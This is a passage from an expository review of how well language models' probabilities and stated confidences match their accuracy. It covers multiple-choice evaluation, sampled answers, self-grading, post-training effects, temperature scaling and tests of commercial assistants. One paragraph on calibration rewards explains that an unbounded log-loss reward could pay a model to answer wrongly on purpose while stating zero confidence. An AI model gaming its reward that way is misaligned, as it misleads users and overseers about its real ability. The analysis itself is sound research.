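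Still, the low ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K seems partly due to luck. The average confidence can't differ from the accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was between 0.77 and 0.88 on GSM8K. On GSMHard it was at most 0.350 + 0.457 = 0.81, and probably close to that, because the model must have been overconfident on most of its answers. Its average token probability may thus have stayed near 0.8 while its accuracy fell from 82% to 35%. That probability happens to be close to the model's accuracy on GSM8K.

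Alves and Vermeersch found that including more tokens made the ranking worse, while Ma and colleagues found that it improved calibration. This may be partly because Alves and Vermeersch added formatting and a detailed answer written after the short one, while Ma and colleagues added the steps that led to the answer, where the mistakes occur. The first study also emphasises AUROC and the second ECE, so the results don't conflict.

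On GSMHard, the researchers got the lowest ECE for every model by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much the probabilities for the final number changed. With Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the ECE to 0.152. However, the method takes more computation because it needs several passes through the network, and the researchers had to choose how much to switch off for each model and dataset, using 100 problems with known answers.

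### Stated confidence and P(True)

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the stated confidences of models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. On three question sets, the stated confidences were typically better calibrated, often with about half the ECE.

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, found that P(True) could be better calibrated than stated confidence. They used four small post-trained models and 2,000 questions from GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Their version of P(True) compares the answer with alternatives. If $a$ is the model's answer and $d_1,\dots,d_K$ are the alternatives, the normalised score is

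$$\frac{e^{P(\text{True})_a/\tau}}{e^{P(\text{True})_a/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{P(\text{True})_{d_k}/\tau}}$$

The alternatives are the other options in a multiple-choice question, or four answers the model generates for an open-ended question. Suppose P(True) is 0.80 for Canberra, 0.30 for Sydney and 0.10 for Melbourne. With $\tau = 0.7$, the value the researchers used for Llama 3.2 3B, the normalised score for Canberra is 0.54.

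| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, normalised P(True) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, normalised P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.510 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.684 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.558 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.600 | 0.675 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation. Without it, P(True) for Llama 3.2 3B had an ECE of 0.161, hardly better than the 0.170 for stated confidence. Hedna and colleagues attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that a model tends to affirm whatever answer it reads. They argue that comparing several answers cancels some of that tendency.

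The formula may also reduce the ECE simply by ruling out high confidences, which would help an overconfident model whether or not the comparison adds information. With $\tau = 0.7$ and four options, a P(True) of 1 for one option and 0 for the other three would give a score of only 0.58. The higher AUROC suggests that the normalised score also contains more information than the stated confidence.

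It is unclear how common this advantage is, because Hedna and colleagues chose these four models for having a normalised P(True) that was better calibrated than the stated confidence. With Qwen 2.5 3B, the normalised P(True) was worse calibrated at every value of $\tau$ they tried. They cite Kalai and colleagues' theorem linking generating to judging, but it is about error rates and doesn't predict which of the two measures will be better calibrated.

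Their main aim was to improve the stated confidence. Their method, SECL, makes small changes to the model while it is in use, moving its stated confidence towards the normalised P(True) without needing an answer key. The ECE of Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence fell from 0.170 to 0.050, which was lower than the ECE of its normalised P(True). But its AUROC only rose to 0.587, and AUROC fell for the other three models, including from 0.600 to 0.521 for Phi 3.5 Mini.

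The researchers also tried a training target from the production setting, the agreement among ten sampled answers. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's ECE to 0.432. Sampled answers from a post-trained model can agree far more often than they are right, and training on their agreement made the stated numbers overconfident too.

The 2023 and 2026 results are compatible, because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer, not with a normalised P(True), and used much larger models. But the newer studies weaken the general advice to ask a model for its confidence. Stated confidence can have a low ECE and still rank answers almost at random, so a halved ECE is less impressive.

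### P(True) and the probability of the answer

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, made an early comparison that drew on all three settings. They sampled four answers to each TruthfulQA question and scored them by sequence probability, by the probability of each answer's letter when the model saw all of them as options, and by a form of P(True). The paper calls its main measure "Calibration-AUC", but this is the AUROC:

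| Score | PaLM 2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.398 | 0.405 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.501 | 0.421 |
| Probability of the chosen letter | 0.532 | 0.480 |
| P(True) | 0.738 | 0.485 |

On TruthfulQA, incorrect answers tended to have a *higher* sequence probability than correct ones. The dataset's misconceptions are a hard test for a measure of text probability. A careful correction may also be longer than a myth, which lowers the correction's sequence probability.

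The letter probabilities did badly, even though multiple-choice tests often give well-calibrated results. Ren and colleagues give two reasons. When several sampled answers are right, the model splits the probability among them, so each gets a low score. When all of them are wrong, the model still has to choose one. Adding "none of the above" and using its probability as a sign of doubt raised the AUROC for PaLM 2 from 0.532 to 0.726.

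P(True) worked well for PaLM 2, but for GPT-3 it was no better than chance, and the best combination of methods reached only 0.517. The comparison is imperfect because each score selected its own answer from the four. The accuracy of PaLM 2's selected answers ranged from 48% with the sequence probability to 59% with P(True).

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, used a stronger alternative to P(True). Five small open models saw the options, and Phalod calculated the log probability of each option's full text, either summed or averaged over its tokens. A softmax over the options turned these into confidences. The AUROCs for Qwen 2.5 7B were:

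| Dataset | Averaged log probability | Summed log probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |

P(True) was the best measure on the science questions. If users accept an error rate of up to 10%, it would let this model answer 46% of them, compared with 33% for the summed log probability. The summed log probability was better than P(True) on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, where it would let the model answer 12% at the same error rate, compared with 0.3% for P(True). The summed log probability also doesn't require a second prompt.

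Results for the other models varied widely. On TruthfulQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.363 for TinyLlama 1.1B, so wrong answers scored higher than right ones more often than not. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rewording the grading prompt raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. In some cases P(True) improved the ranking but worsened the ECE or the Brier score.

The high AUROC of 0.886 may also overstate how well Qwen evaluates its own answers. P(True) was measured on the answers with the highest average log probability, and only 60% of those were correct on ARC-Challenge. Some of the errors may have come from this scoring rule rather than from the model's beliefs, which would make them easier for the model to recognise. The figures for summed log probability are for the answers that scored highest on that measure, so the two sets of answers differ slightly.

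Since 2023, the case for self-evaluation has come to depend more on the task and the measure it is compared with. P(True) looked clearly better than sequence probability for free answers to misleading questions. Its advantage is less consistent over the summed log probability of visible options or the average log probability of a written solution.

### The three settings side by side

| | Evaluation | Production | Self-evaluation |
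|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Probability of each supplied option, usually its letter | Probability of the written answer, or the share of samples with the most common meaning | Probability of "true" for one proposed answer |
| Text the model has read | The question, usually the options, and sometimes solved examples | The question and the part of the answer written so far | The question and a finished answer, sometimes with other samples |
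| What counts as correct | The chosen option matches the key | The written answer matches the reference, usually in meaning | The proposed answer is right, whichever verdict the model gives |
| Cost | One pass per question, or several to average over the order of the options | Nothing extra for token probabilities; often 10 to 50 answers for semantic confidence | One extra pass over the question and answer |
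| Common failures | Preferences for a letter or position; no correct option; errors in the key | Effects of length and wording; grouping errors; the same mistake in every sample | Values close to 0 or 1; sensitivity to the prompt; false beliefs that affect both answer and grade |

Some of these problems depend on the prompt or the model. Ma and colleagues put the grading question directly after the original solution instead of in a new prompt, so the model didn't have to process the solution again. This reduced the extra tokens by 88% with a similar ECE. Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini often chose the first of two options in the prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B often chose the second.

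Nakkiran and colleagues counted answers by meaning and found good production calibration in base models that answered directly. The newer studies described here use mostly post-trained models, and none compares a base model's semantic confidence with its P(True) on the same answers.

### What a disagreement about Canberra can reveal

In the Australian example, Canberra has a probability of 0.70 among the lettered options, a semantic confidence of 0.65 and a P(True) of 0.80. All three measures can be calibrated at once, so their disagreement doesn't show which one to trust.

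Even if the lettered probability and P(True) are both calibrated, they can give the same answer different scores, such as 0.70 on one and 0.80 on the other. Estimating how likely the answer is to be correct given both scores requires a third frequency, the share of correct answers among those with that pair of scores.

That share depends on how much the two measures overlap. If P(True) adds nothing to the lettered probability, it is 0.70. If the lettered probability adds nothing to P(True), it is 0.80. It can also be higher than both. Suppose half of all answers are correct and the two measures provide independent evidence about each answer. The odds then multiply:

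$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 9.3$$

Odds of 9.3 correspond to a probability of 0.90. Complete independence is unlikely, since the same network produces both numbers, but averaging them may still be wrong, because the average, 0.75, isn't the right answer in any of these three cases.

Some disagreements reveal an error even without an answer key. For example, the P(True) values of 0.80 for Canberra and 0.30 for Sydney add up to 1.10. Suppose researchers collect a thousand questions, each with two rival answers that have these values. If both values were calibrated on these questions, 1,100 of the answers would be correct, but each question can have at most one correct answer. P(True) must therefore be too high on this group, though the sum doesn't show which of the two values is wrong.

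If a model has high semantic confidence in an answer but a low P(True), it might be repeating a common mistake that it can identify when prompted to grade the answer. For example, 90% of its answers might be "Sydney" while its P(True) for Sydney is 0.20. The results for PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA fit this pattern, since sequence probability ranked answers worse than chance and P(True) ranked them well. But a confusing grading prompt could also lower P(True), so researchers would need to check that P(True) is high for answers they know to be correct.

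A firmly learned mistake can score highly on all three measures, so agreement between them doesn't prove that an answer is right. Disagreement doesn't show that the model is dishonest either, because the model hasn't asserted any of these numbers.

### Why good calibration does not carry over

A model with the same knowledge can need different confidences in different settings to be calibrated. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions and guesses the other 40. About 10 of its guesses will be right, so it would be perfectly calibrated with a confidence of 1 for the answers it knows and 0.25 for the guesses.

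Without the options, perhaps only one of the 40 guesses is right, so the model's confidence in a guess should fall to 0.025. If it stayed at 0.25, the model would be overconfident by 0.225 on 40% of the questions, and its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.09. Good calibration on the multiple-choice version doesn't show that the model can make this adjustment, or that it can recognise a specific answer as a guess, which self-evaluation requires.

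The model also reads different text in each setting. According to Cao and colleagues, errors build up when a model continues its own text. They can't build up in a multiple-choice test, because the model stops after one letter.

Corrections don't reliably carry over either, even within one setting. Ma and colleagues used questions with known answers to learn an order-preserving mapping from raw confidence to accuracy, and then applied it elsewhere. They used the probability of the final number as the confidence. The results were:

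| Mapping learned from | Applied to | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | −0.209 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | +0.189 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | +0.458 |

The mapping from GSM8K lowered confidence somewhat, which helped on the harder problems, but the mapping from GSMHard lowered it too much for the easier ones. A raw confidence of 0.99 corresponded to a different accuracy on each dataset. However, as few as 50 questions from the target dataset improved calibration substantially, so calibrating a model for a new use may not require many new labels.

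## Evidence from trained assistants and deployed systems

Most people use assistants rather than base models. Developers make assistants by post-training base models, and the loss argument for calibration doesn't cover the kinds of post-training that maximise a reward. Comparing a model before and after post-training shows how its probabilities change.

### The same model before and after

The best-known comparison of a base model with its post-trained version is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which tested both versions of GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU questions. The post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's preferences between answers. For each version, OpenAI sorted the log probabilities of all four answer letters into bins and plotted the share of correct letters in each bin. The base model's confidence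 generally matched how often it was correct, but post-training made the match significantly worse.

Since the plot includes all four letters, overconfidence affects both ends. Letters with a probability near 1 are correct less often than predicted, and letters with a probability near 0 are correct more often than predicted.

GPT-4 doesn't seem to have lost knowledge during post-training. The base and post-trained versions did about equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried, and the post-trained version was much more accurate on TruthfulQA. The same training can therefore make a model's answers more truthful and its probabilities less reliable.

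*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a similar test on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models probably differed in more than size. GPT-4 also knew more medicine (in OpenAI's report, it scored 75% on another medical test, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5), and a model that is usually right has less room to be overconfident.

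These results don't show which part of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral 7B, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a further version trained on pairs of better and worse answers by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. They measured semantic confidence, not log probabilities.

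The theory predicts this, because imitation uses cross-entropy loss and DPO doesn't. But this is only one lineage, and the two training steps also used different data, so the loss function may not fully explain the result.

### How rewards sharpen probabilities

As the theory predicts, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one favours complete certainty in the preferred answer. In practice, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$, $r(y)$ the expected reward for that answer, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. By a standard result, the best compromise is

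$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is calibrated and divides its probability between two answers, with $p$ on the preferred one. Suppose also that it can't tell which of its answers at that confidence are the wrong ones. The expected rewards are then $p$ and $1-p$, and the new probability $p'$ of the preferred answer satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

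The last term is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so the penalty limits the overconfidence but never removes it. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the model's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.65 with $\beta = 1$, and to 0.73 with $\beta = 1/3$.

Xie and colleagues trace this process through the individual updates of PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods. Both weight each update by an answer's *advantage*, meaning how much better its reward is than expected. An answer with even a slight advantage gains probability repeatedly, until the model assigns it nearly all the probability. Both methods limit the size of each update, which slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

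DPO has no explicit reward, but it sharpens probabilities too. For each pair of answers, with $y_w$ the preferred one and $y_l$ the other, it minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi_0(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)/\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts log odds to a probability. Xie and colleagues point out that this fits the probability that people *prefer* an answer, which is different from the probability of writing it.

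The difference can be large. Suppose the starting model gives two answers the same probability, 70% of raters prefer the first, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ returns 0.70, which is a perfectly calibrated prediction of the raters' preferences. For $\sigma$ to return 0.70, the trained model must give the first answer about 4,800 times the probability of the second. The first answer then gets 99.98% of the probability the model gives to the two answers, although 30% of raters preferred the second.

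Raters may also prefer an answer for the wrong reasons. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) traces part of the overconfidence to the reward model, the network that stands in for human raters during RLHF. This network tends to favour answers that express high confidence. If so, RLHF can inflate a model's stated confidence as well as its token probabilities.

### Undoing the damage with one number

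In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of a model trained with RLHF. The method is called *temperature scaling*. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, which has the same effect on the probabilities as

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Researchers usually choose $T$ by minimising the log loss on questions with known answers, then apply it to new questions. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1. At $T = 2.5$, the odds become $19^{0.4}$, or about 3.2 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.76.

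It may seem surprising that one number can undo so much training. The reward example suggests an explanation. With $\beta = 1/3$, two-option probabilities change as follows:

| Calibrated starting model | After reward training | After training and scaling at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

For moderate probabilities, the training in this example has almost the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.4, so raising the temperature by a factor of 2.5 reverses it. Near certainty the effects differ, and raising the temperature by that factor leaves the model underconfident. Real post-training also changes much else, including which answers the model prefers, so this explanation can only be partial.

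With two options, temperature scaling leaves the ranking of confidences unchanged, so it can't improve the AUROC. With more options, the ranking can change. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.60 and splits the rest evenly among three other options. On another question, it gives its answer 0.58 and the only other option 0.42. At $T = 2.5$, the first confidence falls to 0.38 and the second only to 0.53. The first falls further because the remaining probability is spread over three options instead of one, which may or may not be a good reason to trust that answer less.

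A temperature chosen on one task may also be wrong for another. Suppose answers given with 0.95 confidence are right 76% of the time on hard questions and 95% of the time on easy ones. A temperature of 2.5 lowers that confidence to about 0.76, which is correct for the hard questions but 0.19 too low for the easy ones. Ma and colleagues saw errors of this size when they applied a correction from hard mathematics problems to easier ones.

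Choosing a new temperature for every task requires new labelled questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* uses the base model instead of labels to choose the temperature. On medical exam questions, this worked about as well as using labels, which suggests that the base model's calibration is still a useful reference after post-training has changed the assistant's.

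### Overconfident probabilities that still rank answers

A badly calibrated probability can still be a good warning signal. Besides the self-grading tests, Xie and colleagues ran evaluation tests on post-trained models, using tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, and normalised the probabilities of those answers. The tasks included CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HellaSwag, in which the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

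| Model and task | Error rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, CommonsenseQA | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.803 |
| Gemma 3 12B, CommonsenseQA | 0.213 | 0.200 | 0.820 |
| GLM-4 9B, CommonsenseQA | 0.182 | 0.025 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3 4B, HellaSwag | 0.204 | 0.182 | 0.809 |
| Gemma 3 12B, HellaSwag | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.804 |
| GLM-4 9B, HellaSwag | 0.167 | 0.016 | 0.827 |

For Qwen and Gemma, the ECE was close to the error rate, so the models must have assigned probabilities near 1 to most answers, right or wrong. But their AUROC was about 0.8. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 counts as much as a larger one, though it barely changes the ECE. Someone who only wants to send the least certain tenth of the answers to a reviewer could use these probabilities without recalibrating them.

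GLM-4 is an exception, since it was well calibrated on both tasks despite its post-training. Xie and colleagues say that nearly all modern models finish with reinforcement learning, so either GLM-4's training differed in some important way or reinforcement learning doesn't always harm calibration. The same model had an ECE of 0.315 when it graded its own TriviaQA answers. The questions were different, but this is one of the clearest cases of a model that is well calibrated in evaluation and poorly calibrated in self-evaluation.

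### Answers in the assistant's own turn

Post-training also teaches a model to take part in a conversation, in which special markers, called a chat template, distinguish the user's messages from the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of this format from the effect of the training itself, using six open models, three benchmarks and three ways of measuring confidence.

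The training harmed calibration, and the chat format made it worse. Models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an *ownership bias*. The bias wouldn't have affected the original P(True) prompt in the same way, because the answer there is labeled a "proposed answer" and isn't attributed to anyone.

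As a remedy that needs no training, the researchers suggest moving the model's answer into the user's turn when asking for its confidence. This improved calibration by up to 26% and narrowed the gap between the post-trained models and their base versions. The usual improvement will be smaller than 26%.

Temperature scaling would be a poor remedy for this kind of bias. With two options, a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, and no other probability can cross it. Suppose the bias raises P(True) to 0.70 for a group of answers of which only 40% are correct. A very high temperature would lower the 0.70 towards 0.50, but never to 0.40. Subtracting a constant from the logit of "true" could correct the bias, because in this case the bias shifts the log odds, whereas temperature scaling only multiplies them by a constant.

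### Training that rewards calibration

Developers could instead change the reward so that overconfidence no longer pays. Zhang and colleagues describe a method of this kind called RLCR, by Damani and colleagues (2026), in which the model writes a probability $q$ that its answer is correct and the reward includes a Brier score. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, such a reward can be written as

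$$c - (q - c)^2$$

If the answer has a chance $a$ of being correct, the expected reward works out as

$$a^2 - (q - a)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = a$, so the model does best by stating the true chance that its answer is right. If that chance is 60%, stating 0.60 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.20. The first term rewards accuracy. Stating 0.40 for an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.16 on average, so the model has no reason to pick an answer just because its chance of being right is easy to estimate.

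Zhang and colleagues note that the approach works with any bounded proper scoring rule. The log loss is proper but unbounded, so using it can reward deliberate errors. If the reward were correctness minus the log loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model could get exactly 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a probability of 0. With the Brier score, the deliberate error still gets 0, but an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.25.

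This reward calibrates the model's stated confidence. It does not require the token probabilities of the answer to be calibrated, so the model could write "Canberra" with near certainty every time and then state a confidence of 0.70. RLCR may therefore help users a lot while leaving the log probabilities as sharp as before.

RLCR was designed for questions with answers that a program can check. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to predict another model's ratings of open-ended responses. On one set of prompts, agreement with that model's ratings rose only from 0.504 to 0.541, while their own method reached 0.609. Because these ratings don't test correctness, the result is little evidence of how well RLCR works on the tasks it was designed for.

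*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* proposes two variants of PPO that build calibration into the reward and tests them on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. This work also concerns stated confidence.

Xie and colleagues found that the fine-tuning that improved self-grading also made the probabilities themselves more reliable. Averaged over seven tasks, the ECE of Qwen3 4B fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. The choice of training examples strongly affected accuracy. Training the model on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered its accuracy there from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training it on correct solutions it had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. The training data covered all seven test tasks, so the result doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to new kinds of questions.

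### What researchers can read from commercial systems

Anyone with enough computing power can read every probability from an open model, but outsiders using a commercial model get only what the company returns, which varies.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They had committed in advance to comparing token probabilities with stated confidence, but could do so only for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models that they ran themselves. OpenAI returned the five most probable tokens for GPT-4o but no log probabilities for its reasoning model o3. DeepSeek returned nothing usable, and the comparison includes none of the study's five Claude and Gemini models. Kensho's researchers got log probabilities from GPT-5.2 only by switching off its reasoning.

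*Short lists of tokens* mainly affect evaluation and self-evaluation, because a relevant option may be missing from the list. Michael and colleagues gave missing options a probability of 0, and Xie and colleagues did the same for "Yes" or "No" when it wasn't among the 20 most probable tokens. This is harmless when the list covers nearly all of the probability, but can matter a lot otherwise. A missing token can't be more probable than the last one listed, so if "Yes" has a probability of 0.10, "No" is missing and the last token listed has 0.02, the normalised P(True) appears to be 1 but could be as low as 0.10/0.12, or 0.83. In production, researchers only need the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, or none if they count sampled answers by meaning.

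Hidden reasoning causes the same copying problem as written-out mathematics solutions. The final letter or verdict may have a probability near 1 just because the model already reached it in its reasoning. Michael and colleagues warn about this in their own results, because most of their prompts asked for reasoning first.

Researchers can get around this by running the model many times. If it grades an answer "true" in 16 of 20 separate runs, the estimate of P(True) is 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.09. For evaluation, they can similarly count how often the model chooses each answer letter. Semantic confidence needs no adjustment because sampled answers already include the variation from hidden reasoning, but each sample requires a full round of reasoning. Switching the reasoning off restores access to the probabilities in some cases, but the model then behaves differently from the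 one most people use.

*Sampling settings* matter most in production, where using a low temperature or excluding unlikely tokens inflates semantic confidence. If a model starts its answer with "Can" (for "Canberra") 92% of the time and "Syd" 8% of the time, and the software keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%, "Sydney" never appears and semantic confidence rises from 0.92 to 1.

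In evaluation and self-evaluation, researchers can use a formula to adjust the returned probabilities to a new temperature, as long as they know which temperature the service used to calculate them and it returned probabilities for all the options. Semantic confidence depends on the probabilities of every phrasing, so researchers have to sample again at the new temperature. They couldn't do this with o3, which only ran at a temperature of 1.

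### Stated confidence in eleven assistants

Developers could publish these measurements themselves, but they seldom seem to. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists models whose reports cover dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, and finds that none of those reports gives a calibration result, even though the usual measures need only the model's confidence on each question and whether its answer was right. Anthropic's published honesty scores for Claude come from MASK, which doesn't use probabilities. OpenAI's curves for GPT-4 are unusual in showing a commercial model's log probabilities both before and after post-training.

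Most of the evidence on commercial assistants therefore comes from outsiders, who ask the models how confident they are. Michael and colleagues got their main results this way, using 11 models that included o3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered true/false questions, science questions, SAT reading questions and LSAT logic problems, and gave probabilities for their answers. They also judged answers that the researchers supplied and estimated how long people would live.

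On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. That average hides large errors in both directions:

| Model | SAT reading: stated confidence | SAT reading: accuracy | LSAT logic: stated confidence | LSAT logic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| o3 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

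GPT-4o was more confident on the logic problems, where it was usually wrong, than on the reading questions, where it was nearly always right. No single order-preserving correction could fix both averages. The overall overconfidence of 9 points would have been smaller on a set with more reading questions and fewer logic problems.

Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise. If confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. To test this on questions that differ only in difficulty, they told each model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess the age at death. The model then stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US government life tables give the true probability, so a single guess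 is enough to reveal an error in the stated one.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence therefore rose by only about 0.56 points for each one-point rise in the true probability.

The five reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Memorised life tables could account for some of the difference. A language model that checked the written reasoning found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific values from the tables in about 71% of their responses, and o3 in 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one of 751 responses and still had an ECE of 0.040, so memorisation can't explain all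 of the difference.

The results varied even more when the models judged supplied answers, about half of which were deliberately false. Just over 52% of the answers were correct. Average stated confidence was 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for o3. Without a measure of discrimination, o3's low ECE of 0.02 doesn't show that it could tell true answers from false ones, because a model that stated 52% confidence in every answer would have done at least as well.

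The prompt for this task attributed the answers to the models themselves. If these models also have the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured, they may have been more confident in the answers than if the prompt had attributed them to someone else.

The comparison with token probabilities covered three models and left out the supplied answers. The stated confidences usually had a slightly lower ECE than the token probabilities, which tended to be higher than the stated confidences. Tian and colleagues found a larger advantage for stated confidence in 2023. The new result is hard to interpret because the models had usually named their answer in the reasoning before the researchers read its probability. The stated confidences were also much coarser: the six models without extended reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases in the life expectancy test, while fewer than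 1% of the token probabilities were multiples of 5%.

Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable form, which reduced the LSAT set from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 of the many thousands of responses because the model said something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" and they had no rule for scoring such answers. Although few, these were the plainest admissions of doubt, which matter in a study of confidence.

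The newest of the 11 models date from 2025. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frontier models by the Brier score of their stated confidence, partly because this method works without access to logits. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that answers at random with suitably low confidence.

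A less accurate forecaster can get a better Brier score than a more accurate one. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence gets 0.19. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 100% gets 0.25, which is worse, although most people would rather have its answers.
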